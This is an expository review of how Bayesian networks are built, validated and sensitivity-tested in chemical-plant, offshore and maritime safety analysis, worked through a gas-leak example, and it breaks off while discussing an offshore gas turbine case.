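# Validation and predictive performance of Bayesian networks in process, offshore and maritime safety

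## How Bayesian networks are used in plant and marine safety, and what validation means

A Bayesian network is a probability model in the form of a graph. Each node stands for one variable, such as whether gas is leaking or whether the officer on a ship's bridge is tired. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, and each node has a table of probabilities. Safety engineers use these networks to estimate the chance of explosions in chemical plants, of blowouts and leaks offshore, and of collisions and groundings at sea. They call the accident being modelled the top event. The networks are one kind of quantitative risk analysis (QRA), which is any numerical estimate of how likely and how severe accidents are. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence have recently started using Bayesian networks too.

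Most of the literature is recent. *Applications of Bayesian networks in Chemical and Process Industries* (Zerrouki, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues, 2019) found 160 journal articles for the years 2006 to 2018. The annual count rose steeply after 2012 and was highest in 2018. One research group, at Memorial University of Newfoundland, contributed to about 60 of the articles. Research on whether the results are credible has lagged behind. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) observed that industry uses such analysis widely, but academics have done much less research on its validity. Few published Bayesian networks include a test against outcomes.

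### A gas leak and an ignition source

A three-node example is enough to show how Bayesian networks work. Using invented figures, the probability of a gas leak at one plant in one year is 0.1, the probability that an ignition source is present is 0.2, and the two are independent. Arrows run from both to a third node, explosion.

| Gas leak | Ignition source | Probability of this combination | Probability of explosion given the combination | Product |
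|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.001 | 0.00072 |

The fourth column is the conditional probability table of the explosion node. It gives the probability of explosion for each combination of states of the node's parents (the nodes whose arrows point to it). The small values in the lower rows account for causes the model leaves out, such as a bursting pressure vessel. The last column sums to 0.0165, the probability of an explosion.

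The same table can also be used to infer a cause from its effect. If an explosion has happened, the two rows with a leak account for 0.01 + 0.004 = 0.014 of the total probability of 0.0165, so the probability that there was a leak is 0.014 / 0.0165 = 0.85, up from 0.1 before the explosion. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the networks their name.

Larger networks follow the same rule. The probability of any complete set of states is the product, over all nodes, of each node's table entry given its parents, and software does the addition. The tables grow quickly with the number of parents. A node with three yes/no parents needs 8 rows and one with ten needs 1,024, and someone has to supply a number for each row.

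### Why engineers moved from fault trees

The older tool for this job is the fault tree, which starts from the top event and works down through AND and OR gates to the failures of single components. It dates from the 1960s, when the Minuteman missile and Boeing 747 projects reportedly used it (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014, *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*). A fault tree for the example above would probably join the leak and the ignition source with an AND gate. An explosion would then be certain if both were present and impossible otherwise. Its probability would be 0.02, and any explosion would prove that there had been a leak.

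Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, showed that any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network. Each component failure becomes a node without parents, each gate becomes a node whose probability table contains only zeros and ones, and the arrows follow the lines of the tree. The analyst can then replace the zeros and ones with probabilities in between. Their example was an industrial controller with three parallel channels, a majority vote and two power supplies. In the fault tree, losing both supplies always causes the system to fail. If the system also has a spare supply, shared with other systems and available 30% of the time, the probability of failure after losing both supplies drops from 1 to 0.7.

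They also used the controller model to reason from a system failure back to its likely causes. After 400,000 hours of operation, the probability of system failure was 0.22. At that age, a digital input unit was slightly more likely to have failed than a digital output unit (0.106 against 0.093). Given that the whole system had failed, the output unit was more likely to have failed (0.204 against 0.172), because the controller has more redundancy on its input side. These updated probabilities would be useful to a repair crew, and standard fault tree analysis does not give them directly.

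Bayesian networks are also attractive because they can represent dependence between failures. Fault trees treat component failures as statistically independent, which is often wrong in a plant where one bad maintenance shift can disable several devices. Bobbio's *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees* gives the removal of such assumptions as a main reason to use networks. In their review, Zerrouki and colleagues attribute the spread of networks to their ability to update on new evidence, represent dependence between events and handle uncertainty. Many of the articles they reviewed still begin with a fault tree or a bow-tie (a fault tree joined at its top event to a second tree of possible consequences) and convert it, which saves the analyst some of the work of drawing the graph and filling in the probability tables.

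These advantages all concern what a model can express. Converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network without other changes leaves the top-event probability the same, so the conversion is not evidence that the probability is right. Using the network's extra flexibility also requires more numbers, any of which may be wrong.

### Where the probabilities come from

For hardware, analysts usually use failure databases. Portinale and Bobbio took a constant failure rate for each component and converted it into a probability of failure by a given age. Such rates are often generic, describing a class of equipment across many sites. Attia and Sinha, in *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study*, examined a widely used oil and gas risk model on an offshore gas platform and found that its failure probabilities were based on generic frequencies. These may not fit a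 particular platform, which has its own age and maintenance record.

Marine analysts rely more on accident reports. *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks* uses reports from the Dover Strait between 2004 and 2020 to identify human, organisational, technical and environmental factors and arrange them in a network. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used algorithms to learn both the arrows and the probability tables from 234 accidents in which ships struck terminals, bridges, reefs and other objects.

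When records are insufficient, builders of Bayesian networks turn to expert judgement. Yazdi and Kabir, in *A fuzzy Bayesian network approach for risk analysis in process industries*, use it because failure data for process plants are uncertain. Guedes Soares (2026) combines expert knowledge with satellite observations to fill the probability tables of a network for ships in Arctic ice. Such combinations are common, and Hänninen (2014), in *Bayesian networks for maritime traffic accident prevention*, counts the ability to combine data with expertise among the method's strengths in a field where accident data are scarce and have quality problems. She also warns that getting probabilities from maritime experts can be hard, and she calls validation "tricky". These two difficulties are connected, because the records that could test a marine network have often already been used to build it or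 do not exist, and missing records are why its builders asked experts.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the model is the one its makers intended, and validation means checking that it represents the real system well enough for its purpose. Many papers use the two terms loosely, but *The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation*, by Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues, treats modelling, verification and validation as separate parts of its work on maritime accidents.

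In the leak example, suppose a typist swaps two entries in the explosion table, so that a leak alone gets 0.01 and an ignition source alone gets 0.05. The explosion probability rises from 0.0165 to 0.0205. Verification, which here means comparing the table with the engineer's notes, will find the mistake and requires no knowledge of gas.

Now suppose that every entry is as the engineer intended, but that leaks at this plant tend to happen during maintenance, when welders are at work. An ignition source is then present in half of all leak years, even though its overall probability is still 0.2. The probability of a leak and an ignition source together is 0.05 instead of 0.02, and the explosion probability is about 0.030, nearly double the network's answer. Finding this error requires knowledge of the plant, or a record of what happened there, because proofreading the entries would not reveal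 it.

Some published validation is closer to debugging. In *Validation of Human Centred Bayesian Networks*, Tecklenburg and Sill Torres (2025) applied a formal walk-through and a check of qualitative features to a network for a maritime security scenario in which an offshore wind farm's export cable is cut. They report that this improved both the network's design and its numbers. That is a good reason to do such validation, but the improved model may still be very inaccurate.

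### Two meanings of a valid risk analysis

The phrase "well enough for its purpose" does not specify the purpose. Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, argued that what validity means depends on the aim of the analysis. Two of their criteria, which Rae and colleagues quote as V1 and V2, show where the main disagreement lies.

Under V1, a risk analysis is valid to the degree that its numbers match the underlying true risk. This assumes that a true risk exists, for instance as the long-run frequency of explosions among plants like this one. If the network gives 0.0165 a year and the true frequency is 0.05, the analysis fails this criterion, however careful the engineer was.

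V2 is the criterion that the assigned probabilities adequately describe the assessor's own uncertainty about unknown quantities. It does not assume that a true risk exists, so an assessment fails V2 when its numbers do not match what the assessor believes. An engineer might think an ignition source has a 0.3 chance of being present but write down 0.2 to avoid an argument, or confidently give a single figure when she would privately accept anything from 0.05 to 0.5. Another might adjust the probability tables until the probability of the top event falls just below a regulator's limit. Rae and colleagues list results that exactly meet an outside target among the signs of an invalid assessment.

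Accident records therefore affect the two criteria differently. If many similar plants had 50 explosions in a combined 1,000 years of operation, where the network implied 16 or 17, the analysis would fail V1. It could still pass V2, because the old probabilities may have faithfully described what the assessor thought at the time, although she should now revise them. V2 is therefore attainable where V1 is not, but even an ill-informed assessor can pass it. In *On the validation of risk analysis*, a reply to Aven and Heide, Rosqvist (2010) argued that the expert's mental model is key to validating an analysis, especially for rare and very severe accidents. On that view, a reviewer would want to know how the expert thinks the accident happens, as well as the resulting number.

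Which criterion matters depends on how the network is used. If a regulator allows an explosion probability of 0.02 a year, the example network passes with a margin of 0.0035. Rae and colleagues point out that the total error then has to be smaller than the margin. The welders alone would raise the probability to 0.030, which is over the limit. A manager who only has to choose between spending on leak detection and spending on ignition control can tolerate much larger errors, as long as they do not change the ranking of the two.

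Anyone who uses a network to show that a plant meets a numerical limit is relying on V1, even if the analyst describes the probabilities as subjective. Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book on quantitative risk assessment, found that such assessments do not generally meet the criteria of reliability (consistency between analysts and methods) and validity, though some do under certain conditions, depending on their aim.

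### How to score probabilities against outcomes

Testing V1 requires a way to compare probabilities with events that either happened or did not. Statisticians have several, and they measure different things.

In a year with a leak, the example network gives an explosion probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and in a year without one, 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0028. A hypothetical set of records covers 1,000 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant running for one year), with leaks in 100 of them. Explosions occurred in 14 of the leak years and in 3 of the other 900.

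Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Here the observed frequencies are 14/100 = 0.14 and 3/900 = 0.0033, close to the stated 0.14 and 0.0028, so the network is well calibrated on these records. If there had been 40 explosions in the leak years, it would have been badly calibrated, since 0.40 is nearly three times 0.14.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the accident happens. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen explosion year received a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet year, with ties counting half. Of the 17 × 983 = 16,711 such pairs, the explosion year has the higher probability in 14 × 897 = 12,558 and ties in another 3,895, which gives (12,558 + 1,947.5) / 16,711 = 0.87. Pure guessing gives 0.5. A high score does not show that the top-event probability is accurate,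 because dividing every predicted probability by ten would leave the score unchanged, although the network would then predict fewer than 2 explosions where 17 occurred.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an explosion and 0 for none, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.14 scores (1 − 0.14)² = 0.74 if the explosion happens and 0.14² = 0.02 if it does not. Over the 1,000 plant-years the network scores 0.0150, while forecasting zero every time would score 17/1,000 = 0.0170. Almost any model gets a tiny Brier score when accidents are rare, so the score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple baseline.

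An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with outcomes that were not used to build it. Suppose the records used to fill a table contain two cases of an unusual combination of causes, and both ended in an explosion. The table will give an explosion a probability of 1.0 for that combination, and its Brier score on those two cases will be a perfect 0. If 5 of the next 10 such cases end in an explosion, its score on them will be 5/10 = 0.5, worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5. Wang and colleagues used k-fold cross-validation, a common out-of-sample test in which the analyst splits the records into k parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. With ten parts, their 234 accidents would give about 211 for training and 23 for testing in each round. Because every record is an accident, however, the test can show how well a network distinguishes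 between accidents but not how often ships have them.

None of these scores helps much when the top event is very rare. Rae and colleagues give the example of a plant for which a QRA predicts one accident in a million years. The probability of forty years without an accident is above 0.9999 if the prediction is right and still 0.96 if the true rate is a thousand times higher, so such a record hardly helps to distinguish between the two rates.

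### Suokas's ways of checking an analysis

Because direct scoring is often infeasible, safety researchers have looked for other checks. Much of the vocabulary goes back to Jouko Suokas in Finland. For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, he had analysts study the same object independently and in parallel, and compared the hazards they found with those found by other methods and with actual accidents. The analyses produced much useful information for preventing accidents but missed some contributors to them. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) proposed reliability, validity and coverage as measures for the early stages of an analysis, in which analysts identify hazards and model accidents.

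Three of Suokas's approaches make a convenient scheme for sorting evidence about Bayesian networks:

- A reality check compares the analysis with operating experience from corresponding installations. Comparisons with accident frequencies belong here, and so do tests on held-back records.
- A benchmark exercise compares it with a parallel analysis of the same installation, ideally by a separate team.
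- In a peer review, technical experts examine the output. Checklists are a close relative: *Quasa a method for assessing the quality of safety analysis* describes one that looks for deficiencies in how the analysts went about their work.

Only the reality check uses real-world evidence directly, and what it can show depends on what the analyst compares. Suokas and Pyy, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, tested four methods of finding hazards against 51 incidents collected from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. Such a comparison can show that a method overlooks certain causes, but not whether a probability of 0.0165 should have been 0.05.

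*Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) applies all three checks to the "risk barometer" and shows how limited each check can be in practice. The risk barometer, which is not itself a Bayesian network, updates the risk level of an offshore installation from indicators of how well its safety barriers are working. The case was a riser, the pipe that carries oil and gas up from the seabed, which sand and corrosion can wear through.

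For the reality check, the researchers searched accident databases and reports. They found that corrosion was the main failure mechanism in 36% of the offshore pipeline cases in one report, and that sand production directly caused a gas leak on the Norwegian platform Oseberg A in 2013. They took this as confirmation that the method addresses major accident hazards. These findings confirm that the scenario is real, but they do not test the calculated risk level.

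For the benchmark, the researchers compared the barometer with a second method over a simulated 25-year life of the installation. The two curves rose and fell together. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods used the same simulated history and some of the shared pattern came from waves the researchers had put into it. For the peer review, the researchers acted as the reviewers themselves.

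Two of the most common checks on Bayesian networks, sensitivity analysis and the three-axiom test, fall outside this scheme because they compare a network only with itself and with its builders' expectations. The three-axiom test checks whether the output moves in the expected direction when the inputs change.

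## What literature reviews report about validation

Three literature reviews cover safety models of the kind described above. Animah (2024) collected journal articles on Bayesian networks in the maritime industry, and Tecklenburg and Sill Torres summarise the results. Zerrouki and colleagues collected articles on chemical and process plants. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Sadeghi and Goerlandt, 2021) is mainly about validation and covers safety models of every type, all from the journal *Safety Science*.

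| Review | Models covered | Years | Papers | Information on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animah | Bayesian networks in the maritime industry | 2000–2022 | 115 | 76 papers validated in some way; 55 used sensitivity analysis |
| Zerrouki and colleagues | Bayesian networks in chemical and process plants | 2006–2018 | 160 | None |
| Sadeghi and Goerlandt | Safety models of any type | 2010–2019 | 151 | Whether authors attempted validation, by what approach and under what name |

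### Maritime networks

Of the 115 maritime papers, 39 (34%) reported no validation. Sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a network's outputs change when its inputs are changed, was used in 55 papers. That is 48% of all the papers and 72% of those that reported any validation. According to Tecklenburg and Sill Torres, most of the papers that reported validation used only one method. The other methods they list are cross-validation, comparison with earlier models and expert judgement. They give no counts for these, but say that all were much rarer than sensitivity analysis.

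Still, the totals suggest that the share of maritime papers that tested predictions against outcomes is probably below a fifth. Of the 76 papers that reported validation, 55 used sensitivity analysis. The other 21, or 18% of all the papers reviewed, used only the three alternatives, and some of the 55 may have added one of these as a second method. Only cross-validation necessarily involves recorded outcomes. An expert can approve a network without looking at accident records, and an earlier model may have the same faults as the new one, particularly if both teams used the same database. Some of the tests against outcomes will also have been narrow, since cross-validation on accident records alone, like that of Wang and colleagues, cannot show how often accidents happen.

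These figures make it hard to tell whether practice has improved. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres mention about 78 maritime journal papers for 2018 to 2022. If they are counting the same literature as Animah, only about 37 of the 115 papers predate 2018. Those 37 could account for nearly all of the 39 papers without validation, or for very few of them.

### Chemical and process plants

Zerrouki and colleagues sorted their 160 articles by year, journal, application, type of network and country. They did not record validation, so there is no process-industry figure to compare with Animah's 34%. They nevertheless conclude that Bayesian networks "have proven their effectiveness" over fault trees and bow-ties. They base this on the modelling advantages already described, which do not depend on whether the networks give the correct probability for the top event.

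They attribute much of the growth in publications to papers that compare Bayesian networks with older methods. One of these, by Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2011), was the most cited work they reviewed, with more than 300 citations. Khakzad also co-wrote the 2017 review in which Goerlandt and colleagues noted the lack of research on validation, so this criticism comes partly from people who build these models.

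The 160 articles are also not fully independent, because a few groups wrote many of them. About 60 came from Memorial University of Newfoundland, 26 from a group at Delft University of Technology and about 21 from the Australian Maritime College. (These totals may overlap, because a paper with authors in two countries counts for both.) One group's habits could therefore dominate any count of validation. If the Memorial group had validated all its networks and nobody else had validated any, the rate for the whole field would have been 38%.

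Meanwhile, the networks were becoming harder to check. Zerrouki and colleagues describe a trend towards dynamic Bayesian networks, which contain a copy of each variable for every time step, with arrows from one step to the next. The leak example needed one probability of a leak, 0.1. A dynamic version would need two, one for years that follow a leak and one for years that don't. Checking them would require records of the same plants over successive years, rather than just a count of leaks.

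A further review, with Shishir Sinha of the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee as corresponding author, covers the use of Bayesian methods in the process industries to estimate the parameters of a risk model and to update them as new data arrive. It mentions opponents' objection that the methods produce overconfident answers. This is a claim about calibration, which scoring the predictions against events could settle but counting papers cannot.

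### Safety models in general

In their 151 articles, Sadeghi and Goerlandt found no relationship between the type of model and how often authors considered validation, so their review gives no evidence that builders of Bayesian networks validate less than other modellers. They also found no relationship with industry, country of origin, stage of the system's life cycle or safety concept (safety, risk, reliability or resilience). The p-values lay between 0.50 and 0.60, which means that if there were no real relationship, differences at least as large as those observed would occur 50% to 60% of the time.

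This is some evidence that the problem is not specific to Bayesian networks or to shipping, but it is not strong, because 151 articles divided among many categories leave few in each. For example, if authors in one industry validated 50% of their models and authors in another validated 70%, a standard test at the 5% level with 30 articles from each industry would detect the difference only about one time in three.

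Sadeghi and Goerlandt also considered whether the validation in these articles was adequate, and distinguished three aims of validation: establishing confidence in a model, identifying more hazards, and bringing the model's output closer to empirical data. Expert review can serve the first two aims, but the third requires observations. The third matters most to anyone who intends to compare a network's output with a regulator's limit.

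Sadeghi's later thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), draws on two empirical studies, one of academic work and one of industry practice, and concludes that validation is not common among researchers. This seems to conflict with Animah's finding that 66% of maritime papers included validation. The samples differ, and Animah may also have used a looser standard, since Tecklenburg and Sill Torres describe Animah's 76 papers as having "some sort of validation".

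### What authors call validation

Reviewers who count validated models mostly have to accept authors' own descriptions, and authors use "validated" for very different amounts of work. Fan, Yang and colleagues built a network of risk factors in maritime transport accidents and validated it by sensitivity analysis. *Probabilistic Modeling of Maritime Accident Scenarios Leveraging Bayesian Network Techniques* (2023) presents a network built from 5,660 accidents worldwide between 2005 and 2020, with nodes for accident type and severity, time of day and ship size. This network was validated by sensitivity analysis and by comparison with historical accident records. A yes/no count would score the two networks the same, although only the second was compared with accident records. How much that comparison adds depends on whether the records had already been used to build the network, which a yes/no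 count also leaves out.

More precise labels do not always help. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres define predictive validity as the degree to which a model's behaviour and output reflect the real system. They then list four methods of establishing it, following a framework that Pitchforth and Mengersen published in 2013:

- a formal walkthrough, in which the modeller explains the network to an expert and asks for comments
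- a behaviour sensitivity test, in which the modeller raises and lowers the probabilities of parent nodes by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15
- a qualitative feature test, in which the modeller sets nodes to their best and worst states and looks at the result
- a case study, in which the modeller enters the circumstances of a past accident.

Only the case study involves a real event, and a single accident provides very little evidence about whether a probability is right. A reviewer who recorded a successful test of predictions whenever a paper reported "predictive validity" could be wrong three times out of four.

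Reviews can also miss validation that was done. An engineer may compare a network with a plant's incident log but leave the comparison out of the article for lack of space or because the log belongs to the client. The reviewer would then record no validation. There is no way to estimate how often this happens, but authors have an obvious reason to mention a successful test.

Reviews also miss whole groups of models. Zerrouki and colleagues excluded conference papers and book chapters, which would have left out Tecklenburg and Sill Torres's paper, even though it is entirely about validation. Unpublished company models are a larger omission. As Goerlandt and colleagues note, several industries use quantitative risk analysis in design, licensing and operations, and much of that work stays in company files. Sadeghi's thesis reports that practitioners find validation difficult because they lack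 clear guidance on how to do it. Operators might still test their models more than academics do, since they own the incident records, but the little evidence available does not support this.

Outsiders could make up for some missing validation if they had the complete model, but in medicine they usually do not. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) found that 73% of papers did not provide the network's probability tables, and that authors rarely described how they had obtained a network's structure or probabilities from experts. Without the explosion table in the leak example, readers could not discover the typist's swapped entries or test the network on their own plants. None of the three safety reviews gives a comparable figure. Unexplained expert judgement would probably do more harm in plant and marine safety, where builders often depend on it, than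 in medicine, where most of the reviewed networks came from data.

### Whether the reasons for the gap hold up

The usual explanation for limited validation is that accidents are rare, which fits Hänninen's remarks on scarce maritime data. Similarly, Tecklenburg and Sill Torres write that attacks on offshore infrastructure have reportedly increased but remain few, so modellers depend on literature, experts and reasoned assumptions, and have little data left for validation.

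This is a good reason for some top events. Nobody can collect enough records of severed export cables to test a probability for one wind farm. It is much less convincing for shipping accidents in general, since *Probabilistic Modeling of Maritime Accident Scenarios Leveraging Bayesian Network Techniques* covers 5,660 of them, or about 350 a year. Holding back a fifth for testing would still leave 4,528 for building the network. Such a collection lacks the voyages on which nothing went wrong, but that is a problem of record-keeping more than of rarity, and traffic data could help to solve it.

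Engineers can still test the rest of a network when its top event is rare. In 100 plant-years, the leak example implies about 10 leaks and between 1 and 2 explosions. Suppose the true rates are both twice as high, and the plants have 20 leaks and 3 explosions. If the network were right, the probability of 3 or more explosions would still be 0.23, so the explosions are almost no evidence that it is wrong. But the probability of 20 or more leaks would be only 0.002. An engineer with these records should conclude that the leak probability is too low, and would have good reason to distrust the explosion probability that depends on it.

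Tecklenburg and Sill Torres accept this reasoning for part of their network. They rely on experts for the nodes that describe human actions, but consider statistical tests and comparison with historical time series irreplaceable for the weather nodes. They leave those tests to future research. A lack of data does not explain the delay, because weather records are plentiful.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for academics, because companies have legal and commercial reasons to keep incident records private. A company could still run the test itself and publish only the network's Brier score and that of a simple baseline, which would not identify any plant. Readers would know more than they do now, although they would have to trust the company's calculations.

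The remaining explanation, that there is no agreed standard, was never entirely true for Bayesian networks, because Pitchforth and Mengersen's validation framework was available for the last nine years of Animah's period. It became less true in 2025, when *Entropy* published reporting standards for Bayesian network modelling. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) already cites them. Reporting standards can make authors disclose what validation they did, but cannot make them do more of it.

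Sadeghi's thesis proposes 15 tests for validating a Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding hazards in the way a system is controlled. Experts in the method liked the clear guidance when interviewed, but Sadeghi acknowledges that the framework needs further testing to confirm that it is useful in practice. The method also identifies hazards without estimating probabilities, so an engineer with a Bayesian network would still need a way to check the network's probabilities.

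Authors who have no outcome data, no permission to publish and no standard to follow can still print their probability tables and state which check they did. Writing "we varied the inputs and the output moved as expected" instead of "the model was validated" would make an abstract only slightly longer, and it would let reviewers count the checks that were done.

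## Sensitivity analysis and the three-axiom test

Sensitivity analysis is by far the most common check on maritime Bayesian networks. In the simplest form, the analyst changes one probability in the network, leaves the others alone and records how much the output changes. Renooij and van der Gaag (2004) define the task as finding a sensitivity function for every number in the network's tables. The function gives the probability of interest for each value the number might take.

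### Varying one number

In the leak example, let x be the yearly probability of a leak, originally 0.1. The explosion probability is 0.14 in a leak year and 0.0028 in any other year, so overall it is

0.14x + 0.0028(1 − x) = 0.1372x + 0.0028.

This is a straight line. Raising the leak probability by 0.01 always adds about 0.0014 to the explosion probability.

Probabilities that depend on evidence follow a curve instead. Let x now be the first entry in the explosion table, the 0.5 for years with both a leak and an ignition source. If an explosion has happened, the probability that there was a leak is

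(0.02x + 0.004) / (0.02x + 0.00652).

This gives 0.85 at x = 0.5, as before, 0.61 at x = 0 and 0.90 at x = 1. An engineer with no idea what the entry should be could therefore still conclude that a leak was probably involved, provided the other numbers are right.

When one probability x in an ordinary Bayesian network varies, an output probability given evidence follows a function of the form (ax + b)/(cx + d), where a, b, c and d depend on the probabilities that stay fixed. Three calculated points are enough to determine this function. Leonelli, Görgen and Smith (2015) explain why it has this form in *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond*. The probability of a complete set of states is a product in which no number appears twice, so adding up such products gives a straight line in x. A probability given evidence is one such sum divided by another.

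Dynamic networks are an exception, because they use the same table at every time step. If a leak year follows another leak year with probability q, the probability that three more leak years follow the first is q³. The sensitivity functions of these networks can therefore have more complicated shapes.

### Which numbers matter

Even a medium-sized network produces more sensitivity functions than anyone can read. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2001) picks out the important ones using Laskey's "sensitivity value", the steepness of the function at the number's current value. It adds a second measure, the admissible deviation, which is how far a number can move before the most likely outcome changes. For a plant with a regulatory limit, a natural equivalent is how far a number can move before the explosion probability reaches the limit. The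 table uses the earlier example's limit of 0.02 a year.

| Number in the network | Current value | Sensitivity value | Value at which the explosion probability reaches 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a leak | 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| Probability of an ignition source | 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.27 |
| Explosion given both | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Explosion given a leak only | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.094 |
| Explosion given an ignition source only | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.029 |
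| Explosion given neither | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.0058 |

The smallest number, 0.001, has the largest sensitivity value because it applies to the 72% of plant-years with neither a leak nor an ignition source. It covers all the causes that the model leaves out, so it is probably a guess. If the right figure is 0.006, the plant is over the limit. Without the analysis, an engineer might have spent her time on the 0.5 instead.

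The order is different in proportional terms. The leak probability only has to be 25% higher to reach the limit, whereas the 0.001 has to be almost six times higher. The engineer therefore also needs to judge how wrong each number could be, using information from outside the network.

Sensitivity analysis is a good way to decide where to collect data and where to use experts' time. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, recommend it for filling in a network's tables, since experts have to assess many probabilities and are often reluctant to do so. An analyst can start with rough guesses and then ask the experts to consider carefully only the few that matter to the network's output.

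The main weakness of varying one number at a time is that in practice several numbers are wrong at once. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues note in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* that analysts vary one number, or two at most, because larger analyses are hard to compute and interpret. In the leak example, raising any single number by 20% leaves the plant under the limit, but raising all six by 20% gives an explosion probability of 0.026, well over the limit.

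Sensitivity analysis also doesn't test whether the arrows are correct. Welding during maintenance makes leaks and ignition sources more likely to occur together, but the example network has no arrow between them. An engineer could vary every number in the network without discovering this missing dependence.

### Ranking the causes

Many safety papers report a ranking of causes instead of sensitivity functions. A common measure is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is the sum, over all pairs of states, of

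p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

In the leak example, the uncertainty about whether an explosion will happen is 0.121 bits. Learning whether there is a leak removes 0.038 bits on average, and learning whether there is an ignition source removes 0.015, so leaks rank first.

Fan and colleagues ranked 16 factors in this way, using 161 British and Canadian accident reports. The output was the type of accident, such as a collision or a grounding. What the ship was doing at the time ranked first, removing 9.6% of the uncertainty, and the weather ranked last, removing 0.6%. Every record is an accident, so the ranking shows only how well a factor distinguishes one type of accident from another. Weather could therefore matter to safety and still rank last, for example if bad weather, which the network estimates was present in 40% of the accidents, doubled the risk of every type.

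They also used a second measure, True Risk Influence. They set a factor to each of its states in turn, noted the highest and lowest resulting probability of an accident type, and averaged the two distances from the starting value. The probability of a collision started at 20.3%, rose to 39.8% for ships on passage and fell to 3.0% for ships that were towing, so ship operation had an influence of about 18.4 percentage points. Averaged over all accident types, this measure ranked hull type above gross tonnage, while mutual information ranked them the other way round. A ship owner using such a ranking to choose between two safety measures should check that it does not depend on how influence is measured.

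### The three axioms and where they come from

The three-axiom test turns sensitivity analysis into something that a network can pass or fail. As safety papers usually state them, the axioms are:

1. A slight increase or decrease in the probabilities of a parent node should produce a corresponding increase or decrease in the probabilities of the child node.
2. When the probabilities of a parent node vary, the size of its influence on the child node should "keep consistency".
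3. The combined influence of a set of changes should always be greater than the influence of a smaller set contained in it.

Papers commonly credit the axioms to Jones, Jenkinson and colleagues (2010), in *The use of Bayesian network modelling for maintenance planning*. That article is about inspection schedules in a factory, not ships or offshore platforms. The axioms had already appeared in a chapter with the same title in the first author's doctoral thesis at Liverpool John Moores University, Jones (2009), *A Risk-Based Maintenance Methodology of Industrial Systems*. They are rules of thumb and were not derived from anything, despite being called axioms. The chapter gives no source or argument for them, so they may have an earlier origin.

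The second axiom is especially unclear because the thesis does not explain what has to be consistent with what. If it means that equal changes in a parent should have equal effects, every ordinary Bayesian network satisfies it as long as the other parameters stay fixed, since the sensitivity function is a straight line. Fan and colleagues leave out the second axiom and weaken the third, requiring only that the combined influence be no smaller.

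The first axiom has a different problem because some causes do not act in a single direction. In Jones's example, a filter bag in a carbon black factory burns if the gas is too hot and corrodes if it is too cool. A correct network should give a higher failure probability at both extremes, so "an increase in the parent" has no obvious meaning for the temperature node.

### Three published applications

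Jones tested the filter-bag network by setting its four parent nodes to their bad states one after another. The daily probability of failure rose from 0.21% to 15.89% with a temperature spike, to 20.76% with an old bag as well, to 30.01% with a poor operator and to 32% with an equipment failure. Jones concluded that the network satisfied the axioms. However, the changes to the parent nodes were not slight, and Jones added the causes in only one order, which covered four of their 15 possible combinations.

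The network implied a failure about every 476 days, but the plant had recorded only one in three years (1,095 days). Jones took the gap as a sign that simple averages are inaccurate, and used the network's figure to shorten the best inspection interval from 11 days to 7. One failure is too little evidence to show that the network was wrong, since at its rate a plant would have one failure or none in about a third of all three-year periods. But it doesn't support the network either, and the axioms give no way to decide between the two rates.

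An offshore application shows that a model can pass the three-axiom test despite questionable results. In *Applying a Bayesian Network methodology to an offshore gas turbine*, Loughney, Wang and Matellini used a 17-node network to model a generator, based on the layout of the Thistle Alpha platform in the North Sea. They set initial faults to "yes", alone and in pairs, and recorded the effect on turbine overspeed, gas release and ignition. A control system failure lowered the probability of overspeed from 16.09% to 13.6% and slightly lowered the probability of a gas release. Adding a sudden loss of load lowered both further.

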